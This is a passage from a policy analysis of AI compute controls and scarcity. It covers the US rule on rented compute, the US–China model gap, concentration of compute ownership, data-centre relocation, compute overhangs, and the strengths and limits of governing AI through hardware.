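The November 2026 rule on rented compute may hurt more than the earlier controls did. According to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Zhipu's next flagship model, due that month, may slip into 2027, and the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it loses all its foreign compute. ChinaTalk estimates that every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops will delay the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month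 by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require the rule to stop roughly half. The effect depends heavily on enforcement, because the rule exempts computers that only recommend content, and officials have to decide which ones qualify.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out in testimony to Congress that Chinese laboratories are short of money as well as chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even without any controls, those two companies would have bought far fewer chips than Anthropic.

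Beijing has also caused some of the shortage. Washington now allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, but Beijing has in effect blocked their import to make companies buy Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

The timing doesn't settle the matter either. In July 2026 Bloomberg analysts put the gap between American and Chinese models at a record low of 6%, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By early December the best Chinese model scored 47 on a different index, against 65 for the best American one. But the rental rule took effect only on 19 November, too late to affect models already trained. American companies had also begun blocking distillation that autumn, and the index had changed its methods.

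Companies on both sides have reasons to emphasise the effect of the controls. Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12–24 months, a lead that would also help Anthropic. A Chinese company with a late or disappointing model can blame the controls. They probably widened the American lead, but nobody can say by how many months.

### Slower models aren't necessarily safer

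Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The gap may be larger in practice. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

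A model that is several months behind can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A company that runs a closed model can watch for such use and block it, but Zhipu can't monitor, block or recall copies on other people's computers.

Chip controls may encourage open release. A company without enough chips to serve many customers can gain influence by giving its model away for others to run. Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to do this. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes how open licences and low prices speed up the spread of Chinese AI abroad.

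The lag gives defenders some time to fix their software before the capability becomes freely available, but it helps only if they use that time.

### Power goes to whoever holds the chips

When compute is scarce, sellers can choose their customers, and buyers who can pay years in advance get most of it. As AI takes over more jobs, whoever controls the compute will depend less on workers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to do what they think is wrong.

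Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Scarcity can also push weaker developers to rent out their compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI had used both sites to train models that compete with Anthropic's.

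Competition law wouldn't treat this as an extreme case. Google has about 25% of the world's AI compute. If the other four companies share their 46% equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is:

25² + 4 × 11.5² ≈ 1,150

Smaller owners add little to the concentration score, so it is well below 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Calculated by country instead of by owner, the score is at least 5,184, because 72% of the compute is in the United States. The companies compete with one another for now, but one government could give orders to most of them.

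Data centres cost so much that a few rich companies would own most of the compute even if chips were plentiful, so scarcity probably isn't the main cause of this concentration. But a chip shortage makes it harder for a well-funded newcomer to catch up.

### Data centres move to other countries

A developer who can't get power or a permit in one country can build in another. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the model, a one-year delay at an American site costs about $550 million over the data centre's lifetime, compared with $441 million if electricity prices double.

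The United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranked first because its projects take about 22 months from approval to running chips. The United States was second at 24 months, and Germany was last at 42. If American projects took another year, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Three of those four are democracies, so American delays wouldn't necessarily send data centres to authoritarian states.

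Chip controls have already moved a lot of data-centre construction abroad. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. About 94% of the foreign compute that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor.

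The risks depend on the new location. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures. Their ranking leaves out the war in the Gulf. The Iranian military has publicly threatened AI sites, including OpenAI's Stargate campus in the UAE, and by one estimate the price of war insurance there rose nineteen-fold. If the war delayed projects by six months, the UAE would fall slightly behind the United States, and in a long war it would drop to sixth.

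The United States keeps some control when a data centre moves abroad, because the site still needs American-designed chips and, in many countries, a licence to import them. Washington can attach security rules to the licence. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the assumption that other governments will readily give up sovereignty for technology that Washington controls. Those governments have few alternatives today, but they would have more if China could export good AI chips in large numbers.

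### Constraints that lift suddenly

When a constraint lifts, the compute overhang behind it can let AI improve a great deal before anyone has tested the steps in between.

Suppose governments cap the size of training runs for two years. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, and algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If both rates continue, the effective compute available for a run when the cap ends will have grown by:

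chip production continues: 3² × 3² = 81 times
chip production stops too: 3² = 9 times

Without a cap, laboratories would have made the same gain over several generations of models and could have learned from each. The example probably overstates the jump, because researchers who can't run large experiments may find fewer improvements. Still, a cap on training alone leaves a much larger overhang than one that also covers chip production.

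China could see a smaller jump. ChinaTalk estimates China's total compute at 2.5–2.8 million H100-equivalents. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million H200s would more than double that total. They would also provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. Hindustan Times reports that many H200s are already in storage in Hong Kong, so Beijing could quickly ease part of the shortage by letting them in.

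Physical constraints usually lift more slowly than government rules. The buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to full operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A surge in memory production would soon run into a shortage of power or buildings. Sudden jumps are therefore more likely when a government changes a rule than when a factory opens.

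### Rivals who fear being cut off

A country that expects to lose its supply has reasons to stockpile, build its own industry and move faster while it can. Chinese companies stockpiled before the HBM controls of December 2024. A desperate government could also attack or threaten the supplier.

The usual historical warning is Japan in 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off sales that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan had stocks for perhaps two years. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The embargo was only one cause, since Japan was already at war in China, but the shrinking stocks gave its leaders a reason to attack soon.

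In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed close to giving that rival lasting dominance. Their examples range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter everyone from racing. It could also start a war if one side misjudged how close the other was to dominance.

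China has much to lose from a war over Taiwan, but the fewer chips it can buy from the island, the less it would lose if the fabs stopped. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as the United States, but it published that figure before the November rule. ChinaTalk reports that TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi after the rule.

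The race may be less tight than both governments think. If American laboratories held back their models for six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so ChinaTalk expects the gap to stay roughly the same. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest estimating how much of China's progress would continue if American companies slowed down. That requires separating what Chinese laboratories do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States.

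American politicians may not accept any lead in AI as large enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If politicians always want a larger lead, chip controls will never provide the time for caution that their supporters promise.

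### Compute as a means of control

The best-known case for governing AI through its hardware is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues. They give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms:

- Large amounts are detectable, because they need big buildings and a lot of power.
- Suppliers can withhold chips from a particular user, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm.
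- Regulators can count chips and measure what they can do.
- Only a few companies make the most important equipment, so a rule has to bind only those companies.

Governments could use the chip supply to see who can train powerful models, direct compute towards safer or more useful work, and stop a developer that breaks the rules. A shortage helps with all three. When every chip already has a buyer, an unlicensed developer can only get chips that would have gone to someone else, and suppliers lose little by refusing to sell to it.

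Some laws already use training compute to decide which AI developers to regulate. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has presumed that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's developer must notify the European Commission and assess the risks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

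Other proposals would monitor chips or cap computing power. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed a way to check the location of exported chips. That December John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* calls for a fully verifiable data centre and for intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without other countries' cooperation. Such monitoring could let governments check whether others are keeping to an agreement to slow AI development, without having to trust each other.

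Outsiders can already learn some things from satellite images. Cottier and Bye used blurred fans and water vapour to tell which buildings at Horinger were running. But their estimate has a fourfold range, and satellite images can't show who rents the computers or what the renters are training. Smuggled chips are even harder to find. Inspectors and chip records would have to supply the missing information.

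Gaining time in this way also has drawbacks. Expensive compute slows universities and small safety groups more than it slows the largest laboratories. And when a shortage is accidental, like the one in memory, nobody is obliged to do more safety work while it lasts.

### Better algorithms and more suppliers weaken the lever

Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and a dollar buys about 30% more computing. Together they cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability by a factor of 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 a year. For a training run that costs $100 million today:

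after one year: $26 million
after two years: $6.6 million
after three years: $1.7 million

A fixed limit on operations would also stop catching that capability, because a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but the rules would then cover many more companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

Supporters can reply that new dangers usually appear first in the models that use the most compute, so a limit that covers only the leading developers still gives governments a warning before many others can copy them. That warning is useful for problems that defenders can fix within a year or two, such as weak software, but it helps less with dangers that have no lasting defence.

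More suppliers weaken control for a different reason. Suppose each supplier of a vital input is in a different country and has a 10% chance of a long outage over the next decade. Suppose also that each government would enforce a restriction on dangerous buyers with a probability of 90%. If the chances are independent:

| | One supplier | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all supply stops | 10% | 0.1% |
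| Chance that every government enforces the restriction | 90% | 73% |

Second suppliers make the world much safer from an earthquake or a blockade, but they give a dangerous buyer more places to try. Restricting sales also creates new suppliers. Huawei and CXMT would have had less reason to develop AI chips and memory if Chinese companies could have bought the best foreign ones. Even so, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that well-enforced sanctions, extended to key equipment and components, could delay China's independence from foreign suppliers until the late 2030s.

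Governments can reduce the conflict by spreading factories among countries that agree on the same export rules. TSMC's fabs in Arizona protect against a blockade of Taiwan without giving China another source of chips. Keeping a choke point further up the chain also preserves control, since every new leading-edge fab still needs EUV machines from ASML. But this leaves the industry exposed to a fire or a strike at one Dutch company. A second manufacturer would remove that danger, and China is trying hardest to create one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, though it hadn't yet produced working chips.
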